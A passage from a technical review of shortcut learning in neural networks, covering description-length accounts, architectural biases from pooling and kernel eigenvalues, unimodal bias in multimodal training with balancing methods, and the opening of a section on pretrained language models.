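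On this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The measure therefore reflects availability as well as complexity in the ordinary sense. Making a feature 64 times larger hardly changes the length of a program that reads it, but it may well help a network learn the feature sooner.

### Comparing predicted and observed switches

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to decide whether a digit was below 5. In their first scenario, the digit always indicated the correct label and its colour did so in 75% of the images, so predicting from colour alone leaves 0.81 bits of error per example. Colour was easier to learn. As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on the digit when they had many.

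The second scenario shows that more data can also lead a network away from the intended feature. The digit matched the label in only 85% of the images, and colour alone carried no information about the label. Each image also had a pattern of black and white pixels along its right edge, drawn from one of two sets of 50. Red indicated one label when the pattern came from the first set and the opposite label when it came from the second. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could therefore combine them with the colour to predict the label perfectly. Networks relied on the digit most when trained on an intermediate number of images, and abandoned it for the patterns when trained on more. A network trained on less data would have done better on new images with unfamiliar patterns.

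The researchers then varied how reliable the features were and how many patterns the network had to memorise. They compared the dataset size at which the theory predicts a switch in reliance with the size at which the switch occurred. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in value. When colour was less reliable, the network switched to the digit at a smaller dataset size. In the main text, the researchers predict that the network switches away from the digit later when it has more patterns to memorise, but the caption of the matching figure has "earlier", apparently by mistake.

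The theory was wrong about how abruptly the networks would change from one feature to the other. It compares rules that each use a separate set of features, so it predicts a sudden change, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a time. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a rule combining several partly reliable features may often be the best compromise.

The close match is also less surprising because the researchers measured the description lengths by training the same kind of network on one feature at a time, with the others shuffled. They therefore predict how a network will behave when features compete from how quickly it learns each one separately. This is useful, but it does not explain how gradient descent finds the shorter description, and the tests cover only one small architecture and one family of images.

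Compression is another possible explanation for some earlier results in which networks preferred the less accurate feature. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary digits, correcting the errors of the easy feature, at a predictivity of 0.8, takes 0.72 bits per example, and correcting those of the hard feature takes 0.47. The difference is about 65 bits over the 256 training examples, so the easy feature gives the shorter description if the hard one takes more than 65 extra bits to learn. The noisy linear feature of Shah and colleagues was uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so correcting its errors takes only about 0.1 bits per example. If a slab rule took 10,000 more bits to learn than the linear one, it would need about 100,000 examples to make up the difference.

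On this account, both preferences should weaken with enough data. The same should hold for Hermann and colleagues' artificial features whenever the shortcut is less predictive, but they always trained on 3,200 examples, so they did not test this. Pretraining could also reduce the amount of data needed for the switch. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains much of the structure that a complex rule needs, which would leave less of the rule to learn.

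By contrast, when the simple feature is always right, more data of the same kind cannot help, but a small number of exceptions could. In the worked example, if the simple rule fails in 1% of cases, encoding its errors takes 0.08 bits per example. The complex rule then gives the shorter total description after about 12,400 examples, of which only about 124 are exceptions.

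## How a feature's alignment with the architecture affects the choice

On the compression account, a rule is simple for a network if the network can learn it from few examples, so a feature may be simple for one architecture and hard for another. Two linear features can be equally predictive and equally strong, yet differ in how easily a network learns them because they lie in different directions of input space. For images, a direction is a pattern of pixel changes, such as a slow fade from dark to light or a fine chequerboard. Adding a faint fade to every image labelled A and subtracting it from every image labelled B creates a linear feature, and doing the same with a chequerboard of equal strength creates another. A linear classifier can learn both equally well, but many CNNs learn one better than the other.

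### One feature at a time

To measure this effect, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built datasets with a single informative direction. Each example is

*x* = *εyv* + *w*

where *y* is the label (+1 or −1), *v* is a direction of length 1 and *ε* is the strength of the feature. The term *w* is random noise with standard deviation *σ* in every direction except *v*, so a classifier that reads only *v* is always right.

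The inputs were greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. The main experiment used 10,000 training images, with *ε* = 1 and *σ* = 3. For *v*, the researchers used Fourier basis patterns, which are waves of brightness with different orientations and frequencies. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, and high-frequency waves change within a few pixels. They trained a separate network for each wave.

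Logistic regression, a one-layer network, classified new images perfectly with every wave. The CNNs did well with some waves and badly with others, and even DenseNet, a very deep CNN, succeeded with only a few. All the CNNs except LeNet, a small early one, still classified nearly 100% of the training images correctly, so they had memorised noise. When the researchers removed the noise, only LeNet failed with any of the waves. Some waves also took much longer to learn than others, even when the noise was weak.

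Only one feature in these images is informative, so the results show how easily a CNN learns a feature in each direction, but not which of two informative features it would use.

### Why pooling matters

Removing the pooling layers made accuracy roughly equal across frequencies. A pooling layer replaces each small block of values with one number, such as their average. Removing these layers also increases a network's capacity, so excess capacity cannot explain the failures.

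Pooling can destroy information about a feature. Averaging weakens fine patterns, and a row that alternates between +1 and −1 can average to zero. Keeping only one number in every *S* also makes groups of *S* frequencies indistinguishable, so noise from the other frequencies in a group mixes with the feature. Let *p* be the fraction of a wave's power that the averaging lets through. If pooling acts directly on the input, the best possible accuracy is

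Φ(*εγ* / (√2 *σ*)), with *γ*² = *S* *p*(feature) / Σ *p*(other frequencies in the group)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose *S* is 2, the feature is as strong as the noise, and averaging lets through 80% of a slow wave's power but only 20% of the power of the fast wave in the same group. The best possible accuracy is then 97.7% if the feature is the slow wave and 69.1% if it is the fast one.

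In a real CNN, convolutional layers come before the pooling and could filter out the noise first. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use a linear model to show that pooling can slow learning even then. The loss curves most sharply along the frequencies that pooling lets through, and training needs steps small enough to be stable there. With steps that small, the model is slow to learn a feature that pooling weakens.

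### A network's own directions

Fourier waves are convenient, but other directions may better describe a network's preferences. The *neural anisotropy directions* (NADs) of an architecture are perpendicular directions that span the input space, ranked by how strongly the network tends to separate data along them. To estimate them without training data, the researchers created many untrained networks with random weights and computed the slope of each network's output with respect to every pixel. They then found the directions in which these slopes varied most.

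CNN accuracy fell steadily from the first NADs to the last, but not from low to high frequency. The first NADs of ResNet-18 combine several widely separated frequencies, and those of DenseNet-121 are not ordered from low to high frequency. So it is only roughly true that CNNs prefer low frequencies.

The researchers proved that logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units have no preferred direction. A fully connected network with three hidden layers generalised perfectly in every direction they tested, while VGG-11, a CNN, succeeded in only a few. But another CNN, ResNet-18, learned the feature perfectly in any direction when given enough images.

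### Photographs with an added feature

In a further experiment, the researchers made two features compete by adding an artificial one, which they call a carrier, to the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The carrier's values indicated the category perfectly, and its strength was equally small wherever they placed it. They trained a ResNet-18 for each placement and tested it on photographs without the carrier.

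Accuracy on ordinary photographs was very low when the carrier lay in the first NADs, but the network generalised to them almost perfectly when it lay in the last. Since the carrier's strength and predictivity stayed the same, its direction must have determined whether the network learned to use the objects. The test may exaggerate how far the network ignored the objects, because ordinary photographs also vary along the carrier's direction. A network that relies partly on the carrier could mistake this variation for the carrier of another category.

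The researchers also reversed the order of the NADs in CIFAR-10, so that image content along the first direction moved to the last, and so on. This only rotates the input space, so no information is lost. CNNs still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower. The result shows that ordinary image features suit CNNs. It doesn't show that one feature displaced another, because the experiment added no competing feature.

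### Eigenvalues and learning speed

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, derived the NADs from the neural tangent kernel. They use a table *M* of mixed derivatives, averaged over inputs. Each entry measures how much a small change in one weight would change the slope of the output with respect to one input number. For normally distributed inputs, the alignment between the kernel and the linear function *u* · *x* is

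*α*(*u*) = ‖*Mu*‖²

Alignment is high when small changes to the weights can make the network much more sensitive to the input direction *u*. In this approximation, the NADs are the right singular vectors of *M*, ranked by ‖*Mu*‖. If *u* · *x* is an eigenfunction of the kernel, its alignment is its eigenvalue.

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue *λ* shrinks as e^(−*λt*), where *t* is the training time multiplied by the learning rate, so eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues are learned faster.

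Suppose a network that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + 0.1*w*₂*x*₂ is trained to predict the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂. The architecture fixes the factor of 0.1, as pooling might, and training adjusts only *w*₁ and *w*₂, starting from zero. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the features are independent, their eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, the squares of the two factors.

| Training time | First feature learned | Second feature learned |
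|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 3% |
| 30 | 100% | 26% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% |

The network also learns the second feature, but takes a hundred times as long. Each feature has its own error, which only that feature can reduce.

Now suppose that both features always equal the label *y*, and the task is to predict *y*. The features share one error, as in the one-layer example of gradient starvation. Their final contributions to the score are 0.99 and 0.01. Longer training doesn't change them, because the two features form a single pattern in the training data, with an eigenvalue of 1.01, and there is no slower component to learn. A fixed factor of 0.1 in the architecture has the same effect as making the second feature ten times weaker in the data.

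A network therefore keeps ignoring a feature it learns slowly when it has already used another feature to fit the same labels. It can also keep ignoring the slower feature when it has few enough examples to memorise, as in the tests with a single wave. If the faster feature sometimes predicts the wrong label, training to reduce the remaining errors favours learning the slower one. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour first, and the digit became dominant later. Lim and colleagues used digits whose colour matched the label in 95% of the training images and in half of the test images. A fully connected network learned to use the digit, but colour still caused errors. It reached about 92% accuracy on the test images, compared with over 98% when trained on ordinary digits.

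### Faster learning is not always greater final influence

The eigenvalues also depend on the data. For the linear network and clustered data that Lim and colleagues studied, the eigenvalue for the direction of a cluster is

*λ* = *σ*² + *π*‖*μ*‖²

where *σ*² is again the variance within clusters, *π* the cluster's share of the examples and *μ* its centre. Larger clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues, so a network learns a shortcut that most examples share faster than a feature that distinguishes the exceptions.

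In the earlier example, each cluster held 45% or 5% of the data and had a centre of length 1. The table compares how fast the network learns each cluster's direction with the final weight it gives that direction.

| Variance within clusters | Learning speed, large to small cluster | Final weight, large to small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

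As variance increases, the two features differ less in learning speed but more in final weight. A large eigenvalue gap is therefore a poor guide to how unevenly a fully trained network will weight them. Experiments with a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters agreed with the second column of ratios. Changing the cluster sizes moved the decision boundary only when the clusters were widely spread.

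The evidence from photographs is weaker. Lim and colleagues compared the shortcut label with the correct label on their measure of availability after 1,000 training steps. With cross-entropy loss, the shortcut label's average lead over five runs was 0.098 ± 0.013 for coloured digits and 0.020 ± 0.016 for CelebA. For Waterbirds it was 0.015 ± 0.045, which is too variable to show a difference. The Waterbirds lead was clearer with squared loss (0.018 ± 0.008).

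Alignment also depends on the starting weights. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on images in which 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. When the network started from random weights, the colour-based label was more available early and late in training, and the network relied more on it. With weights pretrained on ImageNet, the correct label was more available throughout, and the network relied more on that label instead. ImageNet contains many images of dogs and cats, so pretraining had already taught the network much of the harder feature, species.

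### High-variance directions and noise

For a linear kernel, the top eigenfunctions follow the directions in which the data vary most. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* extends this to a two-layer ReLU network, using a quadratic approximation to its kernel and inputs of length 1. If Θ is the largest angle between the leading patterns of the data and those of the kernel, the theorem gives

sin Θ ≤ (3/2π)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*²) / *δ*

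where *N* is the number of examples and *ρ* is the greatest similarity between any two of them. The gap *δ* is the difference between the smallest leading eigenvalue of the data and the next one down.

This bound is useful only when a few directions dominate the data. With 1,000 images and a greatest similarity of 0.9, it falls below 1 only if the gap exceeds 387, which is large given that all the eigenvalues add up to 1,000. The printed bound also appears to omit the effect of a constant term in the kernel. Whatever the data, that term can make the kernel's leading pattern one that gives every input the same score. Such a pattern can't separate the labels, so the link between variance and early learning may still hold, but the theorem needs correcting.

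A second theorem suggests why noise could make a network rely more on a shortcut. When random noise of size *σ* is added to the table of similarities between examples, a pattern whose eigenvalue *β* is no larger than *σ* is hidden by the noise. For a stronger pattern, the squared overlap between the true pattern and the one recovered from the noisy table is 1 − *σ*²/*β*². With *σ* = 1, a shortcut with an eigenvalue of 3 has a squared overlap of 0.89, while a core feature with an eigenvalue of 0.9 has almost none.

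Adding noise to the coloured digits increased the network's reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller training batches reduced that reliance. The explanation for this batch-size effect assumes that the network has separate subnetworks for colour and digit, so it is more speculative than the experimental result.

### Low frequencies in photographs

Low-frequency patterns are often the high-variance directions in photographs. Şirin and colleagues, who found that ResNet-50 neglected fine texture when recognising types of ground, also studied tasks such as classifying microscope images of tissue and identifying textiles. They removed more and more frequency components from the images, starting with the lowest. At each step they trained a new network on the filtered images and tested it on images filtered the same way.

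Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% on images of the same kind as the training data. Networks trained on full images had therefore neglected fine detail that would have made them more accurate. On CIFAR-10, where overall shape is more useful, the gain was only 0.6%. Removing one component at a time from the test images showed that, for networks trained on full images, most of the accuracy in the texture tasks depended on a few low frequencies.

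The networks' reliance on low frequencies made them fragile. Fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, lowered accuracy by up to 70%. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 40% in fog, and by 8% and 4% in two tests with objects photographed in unfamiliar settings.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because low frequencies carry most of the energy in natural images and so differ from higher frequencies in strength as well as direction. The tests with single waves avoid this problem by giving every wave the same strength, but their images are much less realistic.

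### How far the kernel describes trained networks

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the kernel on ordinary networks by relabeling CIFAR-10 photographs with the sign of one kernel eigenfunction at a time. Networks learned eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues more slowly and less accurately. The kernel also correctly predicted which linear features CNNs would learn more easily.

It predicted the order of difficulty much better than it predicted the accuracy. Models with a fixed kernel did better on the eigenfunction labels than the networks they approximated, but worse on the linear features. One reason is that a real network's kernel changes during training, mostly by becoming more aligned with the function the network is learning.

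This change in the kernel speeds up learning but does not always improve accuracy. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the 400th eigenfunction, then used its final kernel to build a linear model. That model fitted the training labels much faster than one built from the starting kernel, but was less accurate on new images. The change greatly improved some models' accuracy on a more natural task, separating five CIFAR-10 categories from the other five.

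These tasks each had only one function to learn, so they do not show how a changing kernel affects two competing features. If the kernel strengthens whatever the network is already learning, it could increase the gap between the feature learned faster and the other one, much as a second layer did in the gradient starvation example.

### Comparing kinds of network

When one feature is much simpler than the other, the network's architecture seems to have little effect on which one it uses. All three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues compared, including a vision transformer, relied on colour, and all three in Shah and colleagues' experiments relied on the linear feature.

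A fully connected network can favour colour without having a preferred direction of its own, because the data can give colour the larger eigenvalue. A change of colour affects every pixel of an object in the same way, whereas a change of orientation brightens some pixels and darkens others. Şirin and colleagues report similar conclusions about low frequencies for ResNet-50, the smaller CNN MobileNet-V3 and two small vision transformers. Standard vision transformers have no pooling between their layers, so pooling cannot fully explain the preference for low frequencies in photographs.

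Architectures differed most clearly in the tests with one feature, where fully connected networks learned directions that CNNs failed to learn. For two linear features that differ only in direction, the kernel account predicts that a fully connected network will use both about equally and that a CNN will favour the one in the earlier NAD. The carrier experiment partly supports this for ResNet-18, but each carrier competed with the objects in the photographs, not with a second carrier in another direction.

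## Joint training on two modalities

A network that learns from sound and video usually processes each modality with a separate *encoder*, a stack of layers that turns the raw input into a list of activations. Later layers combine the two lists into one set of scores. *Joint training* starts from random weights and trains both encoders at the same time. Gradient starvation can then leave one encoder with little to learn from. Relying on one modality at the expense of another is called *unimodal bias*.

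Adding a second modality can make a network less accurate, even though the network could give it no weight. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) cite a 2020 study by Wang and colleagues in which networks trained on images and sound recognised human actions less accurately than networks trained on images alone. They also cite examples of networks that answered questions about pictures from the wording of the question and ignored the picture.

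### Early, intermediate and late fusion

*Fusion* is the step that combines the modalities. In *early fusion*, the first layer mixes both inputs and every later layer is shared. In *late fusion*, each modality has its own network until near the end, when the outputs are added or passed to one final classifier. *Intermediate fusion* uses some separate layers followed by shared ones, or connections that let the encoders exchange information. Early fusion is awkward for sound and video because they have different shapes and sampling rates.

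Linear networks, which have no activation functions, are simple enough to show how the point of fusion affects the competition. Suppose each modality supplies one number, *x*_A or *x*_B, with an average of zero. A late-fusion network passes each number through two layers of its own and adds the results. Training minimizes squared error, starting from very small, equal weights.

Let *c*_A and *c*_B be the covariances of the two numbers with the label, *c*_AB their covariance with each other, and *v*_A the variance of *x*_A. Assume *c*_A > *c*_B > 0. At first the scores are close to zero, so the effective weight on each modality grows at a rate proportional to the weight's size times that modality's covariance with the label. The weight on A becomes large while the weight on B is still tiny, which is called the *unimodal phase*.

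Once the network has learned A, the signal for B changes from *c*_B to

*c*_B − *c*_A*c*_AB/*v*_A

which is the part of B's covariance with the label that A has not already explained. Provided that this is still positive, the ratio of the two learning times is approximately

*t*_B/*t*_A = 1 + (*c*_A − *c*_B) / (*c*_B − *c*_A*c*_AB/*v*_A)

The formula follows from the compounding growth. Both weights must grow by about the same amount on a logarithmic scale. When A's weight has grown by that amount, B's weight has completed a fraction *c*_B/*c*_A of this growth and must complete the rest at the new rate.

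The table applies the formula to two modalities, A and B, which each have a variance of 1, using *c*_A = 0.8 and *c*_B = 0.6. The label also has a variance of 1, and A alone explains 64% of that variance.

| Correlation between modalities | Learning time of B, relative to A | Extra share of the label's variance that B explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.3% |
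| 0.75 | never learned | 0% |

Correlation between the modalities lengthens the unimodal phase. In this example, it also reduces how much B adds to A. So when the delay is longest, a network that stopped training before learning B would lose little accuracy on ordinary data.

Moving the fusion point earlier shortens the phase. One example is a three-layer network in which every weight starts at 0.01. The modalities are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and their covariances with the label are 1 and 0.5.

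| Fusion | Learning time of B, relative to A |
|---|---|
| At the first layer | about 1 |
| At the second layer | about 1.05 |
| At the third layer | about 2 |

With fusion at the third layer, B's three tiny weights have to grow without help from A. With fusion at the second, learning A has already enlarged the shared layer's weights by the time the network learns B, which helps it learn B. With fusion at the first, each modality has only one weight of its own, so B's weight grows in step with A's.

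However, early fusion doesn't always prevent a network from ignoring an informative feature. Shah and colleagues' fully connected networks combined all their inputs in the first layer and still ignored every slab feature. Slab features have no covariance with the label, so the linear theory doesn't cover them.

### When the modalities are fully redundant

Two sufficient modalities can carry exactly the same information. Suppose *x*_A = *y* and *x*_B = 0.5*y*, as with the strong and weak features in the earlier gradient starvation example. Their covariances with the label are 1 and 0.5, and *c*_AB is 0.5. After the network has learned A, the signal for B is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the predicted learning time for B is infinite.

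The network still uses B slightly, because B's weight grows a little before A removes the error. If both effective weights in the two-layer late-fusion network start at 0.01, training ends with A contributing 0.95 to the score and B contributing 0.05. If they start at 0.0001, B contributes only 0.005. The squared error is then zero, so further training changes nothing. With early fusion, A would contribute about four times as much as B, as in a one-layer network.

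The network ignores B permanently only if the redundancy is exact. If A also contains a little independent noise, with a variance of 0.01, B can help cancel the noise's effect. The network then learns B, but this takes about 100 times as long as learning A.

A modality can also become redundant through memorisation. Suppose A consists of 1,000 numbers and there are 500 training examples. Some weighting of those numbers will almost certainly fit every training label exactly, even if A predicts new labels badly. If the network finds such a weighting during the unimodal phase, there is no training error left to make it learn B. The bias is then permanent, although B would have improved accuracy on new data. Stopping training early is the usual protection against memorisation, but here it could end training before the network has learned B.

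### The first modality learned may be the less useful one

A modality's covariance with the label depends on the modality's scale as well as on how well it predicts the label. Suppose A has a correlation of 0.4 with the label and a standard deviation of 3, while B has a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. If the label has a standard deviation of 1, the covariances are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The network learns A first, although A explains 16% of the label's variance and B explains 64%. If A and B are uncorrelated, B takes one and a half times as long to learn as A.

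Rescaling both inputs to the same standard deviation would reverse the order in this example. Correcting for scale is harder in real data, because many inputs that repeat the same information act like one large input, as with the amplified features of Hermann and colleagues. A video has far more numbers per second than its soundtrack, and much of the image may repeat the same background.

### Competition decided by the starting weights

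Chance can also decide which modality a network learns. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved this for a late-fusion network that has one layer of units for each modality and fixed output weights of 1. In its data, each of *K* labels has a characteristic pattern in each modality, and each example mixes the pattern for its own label with patterns from other labels and noise. In most examples the correct pattern is the strongest in both modalities, so either modality is enough to identify the label. In a small fraction *μ*ᵣ of examples, modality *r* is *insufficient*, because its correct pattern is weaker than the patterns from other labels.

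The units use a smoothed ReLU. For inputs between 0 and a small threshold *β*, their output is

*σ*(*x*) = *x*^*q* / (*qβ*^(*q*−1)), with *q* at least 3

and above *β* it rises in a straight line. For a given label and modality, let Γ be the best match between the correct pattern and any of that label's units. Early in training, each step of gradient descent changes it by approximately

ΔΓ = *ηA*Γ^(*q*−1)

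where *η* is the learning rate and *A* is roughly constant. Growth of this kind greatly magnifies a small head start. With *q* = 3 and equal values of *A*, a match that starts at 0.011 reaches 1 when one that started at 0.010 has reached only 0.1. A 10% lead has become a tenfold one. In the two-layer linear network, two equally strong modalities would have kept the original 10% difference.

The strength of the modality matters too. The winner for each label is the modality with the larger value of

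Γ(0) × *d*^(1/(*q*−2))

where Γ(0) is the match at the start and *d* is proportional to the average of the pattern's strength raised to the power *q*. With *q* = 3, a pattern that is twice as strong has eight times the value of *d*, so the other modality needs a starting match more than eight times as good to win. Huang and colleagues proved that the weaker modality nevertheless keeps some chance of winning, although the chance can be very small.

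Once one modality wins, the match for the other stays near its starting level until the loss has almost converged. The trained network classifies every training example correctly, but the losing encoder by itself has an error of at least 1/*K* on new data, where *K* is the number of labels. The researchers describe this as almost random guessing, which overstates the result. Random guessing has an error of 1 − 1/*K*. With 100 labels, that is 99%, while the bound only guarantees an error of at least 1%.

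A corollary gives the error of the whole network as approximately

*p*₁*μ*₁ + *p*₂*μ*₂

where *p*ᵣ is the probability that modality *r* wins, averaged over the labels. Suppose the modalities are insufficient in 4% and 10% of examples and the better one wins 70% of the time. The joint network's error is then 5.8%, compared with 4% for a network trained on the better modality alone. If the insufficient examples in the two modalities are independent, both would fail together in only 0.4%. A network that used both could get close to that figure.

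In the experiments with two perfect features, either feature was enough to predict the label, but real modalities are rarely both sufficient. A microphone picks up little from a silent gesture, and a camera doesn't record someone speaking off screen. Neglecting a modality can therefore lower test accuracy even without a distribution shift.

Huang and colleagues also trained networks to classify items from pictures and text. The best single-modality network was more accurate than the joint network. When they froze the image encoder from joint training and tested what it had learned, accuracy on some categories, including "fabric" and "business", fell to zero, although a network trained only on images could recognise some of those items. This difference between categories is consistent with a separate competition between the modalities for each label.

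The theorem depends on the shape of the smoothed ReLU near zero. An ordinary ReLU has a constant slope for all positive inputs, so with fixed output weights a unit's growth would not accelerate in this way. In deeper networks, growth also accelerates because it compounds, as in the earlier two-layer example. The proof doesn't establish how strong that effect is in the networks people normally use.

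### Measuring greedy learning

Wu and colleagues tested the related *greedy learner hypothesis*, according to which a network relies mainly on the modality it learns from fastest. Their networks had two convolutional branches, one for each modality, with *fusion modules* between corresponding layers. Each module averages each feature map from both branches over space, combines the averages, and uses the result to strengthen or weaken individual maps. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the network averages the two.

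Training minimises the sum of the two branches' losses. Each branch can reduce its loss either by learning from its own modality or by using the information that arrives through the fusion modules.

The researchers measured this with the *conditional utilisation rate*. For modality 1 given modality 0, it is

*u*(1|0) = (accuracy of branch 0 − accuracy of branch 0 without modality 1) / accuracy of branch 0

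The researchers removed modality 1 by replacing the information it sends to the fusion modules with its average over the training set. The rate is the fraction of its accuracy that branch 0 then loses, so a fall from 80% to 40% gives a rate of 0.5. They computed the reverse rate in the same way and used the difference between the two rates to measure imbalance.

A network was trained to recognise hand gestures from ordinary colour video and depth video, which records distance. Its colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, so the rate for depth given colour was 0.63. Its depth branch lost 1% of its accuracy without colour information, a rate of 0.01 for colour given depth.

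A rate near zero can also mean that a branch has learned its own modality so well that the other adds little, so two low rates don't imply neglect. The measure also scores the branches separately, whereas the model's final answer averages their outputs. It is most informative when one rate is high and the other is low, as here.

To separate systematic preferences from luck, the researchers trained many networks with different starting weights and learning rates. They used three datasets:

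- Pairs of coloured and grey images of the same digit. Colour strongly indicated the digit in training but much less so in validation.
- Front and rear views of three-dimensional objects in 40 categories.
- Colour and depth videos of 25 hand gestures.

The average imbalance was about 0.3 across 80 networks trained on the digits, 0.1 across 27 trained on the objects and 0.4 across 60 trained on the gestures. When both branches instead received identical copies of one modality, the imbalance varied evenly around zero, so neither copy had a consistent advantage. The consistent preferences in the main experiments must therefore have come from differences between the modalities, although chance also affected individual networks.

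The front and rear views were about equally useful, since networks trained on one view alone reached 89% and 88% accuracy. Yet many networks trained on both views used them unevenly. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights made the imbalance worse. This fits the earlier two-layer example, in which using only the strong feature required the smallest weights.

Even with greedy learning, joint training was sometimes slightly more accurate than the best single modality, as on the objects (90.1% against 89.3%) and the gestures (79.8% against 77.6%). On these data, the networks gained something from the second modality, unlike the network in Huang and colleagues' theorem.

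### Ways to balance the modalities

Balancing methods are meant to keep one encoder from removing the error before the other has learned. Their effects are easy to compare in the two-layer example with fully redundant modalities, where ordinary training left one modality contributing 0.95 and the other 0.05.

*Separate learning rates* let the slower encoder take larger steps. Doubling the rate for B makes both effective weights grow equally fast, and training ends with contributions of 0.67 from A and 0.33 from B. Tripling the rate changes the contributions to 0.28 from A and 0.72 from B. A fixed rate therefore needs careful tuning, and a good setting for one dataset may not suit another.

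*Gradient modulation* adjusts the rates during training. It compares how much each modality currently contributes, then shrinks the updates to the encoder that contributes more. In the example, a rule that kept the two contributions equal would end with 0.5 from each. Contribution is harder to define in a large network whose encoders don't make separate predictions.

*Modality dropout* hides one modality in randomly chosen training steps. When A is hidden, the network still makes errors, which it can reduce only by learning to use B. If training shows A alone, B alone and both together equally often, the average loss in the example is lowest when A and B each contribute 0.67, whatever their relative strengths. The score with both present is then 1.33 instead of 1, so the network is overconfident when neither modality is missing.

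*Encoder pretraining* trains each encoder separately before joining them. In the example, each modality first learns to contribute 1 by itself. The combined score therefore starts at 2, which is too high, and joint training reduces the contributions to 0.38 from A and 0.62 from B. Both modalities still contribute because neither had to learn while the other was removing the error it learns from.

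The method that Wu and colleagues developed resembles both gradient modulation and modality dropout. Their earlier measure of imbalance required test accuracy, so they needed something cheaper to compute during training. For each set of weights *θ*, they add up

‖gradient‖² / ‖*θ*‖²

over the training steps so far. The *conditional learning speed* of modality 1 given modality 0 is the logarithm of this total for the fusion layers feeding branch 0, divided by the total for branch 0 itself. A high value suggests that branch 0 is learning more from the other modality than from its own.

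After one ordinary pass through the data, the algorithm compares the two speeds. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it takes five *rebalancing steps*. During these steps, it holds the signal from the fusion modules to the neglected modality's branch at its recent average, so that branch has to learn from its own input. The researchers compared this *guided* version with a *random* version, inspired by modality dropout, that chose at random between ordinary and rebalancing steps.

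| Test accuracy | Digits | Objects | Gestures | Gestures, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single modality | 99.1% | 89.3% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Ordinary joint training | 45.3% | 90.1% | 79.8% | 83.2% |
| Random rebalancing | 74.1% | 91.4% | 79.9% | 82.6% |
| Guided rebalancing | 91.0% | 91.4% | 80.2% | 83.8% |

The large gain on the digits was measured on a dataset designed so that relying on colour lowers accuracy. The guided network was still less accurate than one trained on grey images alone, because its answer included the colour branch's prediction. Its grey branch reached 99.2% by itself. When a modality helps little on new data, leaving it out may be better than balancing it.

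On the objects, both versions raised accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points, so measuring the learning speeds gave no clear advantage over choosing steps at random. With three views of each object, the guided version raised accuracy from 91.2% to 92.5%. Its gains on the gestures were only 0.4 and 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance, since each figure is an average of three runs and the standard deviations for the guided networks were 0.7 and 1.5 points.

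Better balance did not reliably improve accuracy. On the gesture data, the random version reduced the average imbalance from about 0.4 to 0.1, while the guided version reduced it only to about 0.3. Yet the random version was no more accurate than the guided one, and with pretrained weights it was slightly less accurate than ordinary joint training. More even use of the modalities is therefore not enough evidence that a method improves the network.

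Pretraining on a large collection of action videos improved gesture accuracy more than either form of rebalancing. It raised the accuracy of ordinary joint training by 3.4 points and that of the best single modality by 1.4. Some of the extra gain may come from the two encoders being more evenly matched at the start, but pretraining also taught them things about movement that they could not learn from 1,050 training clips. Separating these effects would require a comparison with encoders that were each pretrained only on the gesture clips.

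Wu and colleagues describe another method, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, that estimates how quickly each branch generalises and overfits, then changes the weight of each branch's loss. It needs repeated tests on held-out data, which Wu and colleagues consider computationally demanding and unstable for small datasets. Wu and colleagues also tested RUBi, which was designed to stop networks from answering questions about pictures from the text alone. It improved accuracy slightly on the objects but lowered it on the digits and for the pretrained gesture networks. A correction for unimodal bias in one task may not work in another, even if networks neglect a modality in both.

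## Competing cues in pretrained language and multimodal models

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. *Pretraining* adds an earlier stage, in which a model learns from a large, general dataset. A language model, for example, learns to predict hidden or upcoming words. Developers then adapt the model to a task by *fine-tuning*, which continues training on labelled examples, or by describing the task in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

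Pretraining changes which features a network can easily use. An untrained network can easily detect whether a sentence contains the word "often", but needs many examples to learn to tell whether a verb agrees with its subject. A pretrained language model has already had to track subjects to predict verbs, so both features may be easy for it to detect. In the experiment with dark cats and light dogs, pretraining on ImageNet similarly shifted the network's reliance from colour to species.

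Pretrained models still take shortcuts. In 2019, Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from Google, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another. It answered that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. That rule gave the wrong label for 10% of the training examples with such an overlap. Probes could also identify who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

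### How many separating examples a model needs

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. In their data, a target feature always indicates the correct label, and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. A model can learn not to rely on the spurious feature from *separating examples*, in which that feature appears without the target and the label is negative. The researchers predicted that a model would need fewer of these examples if the target was easier to extract.

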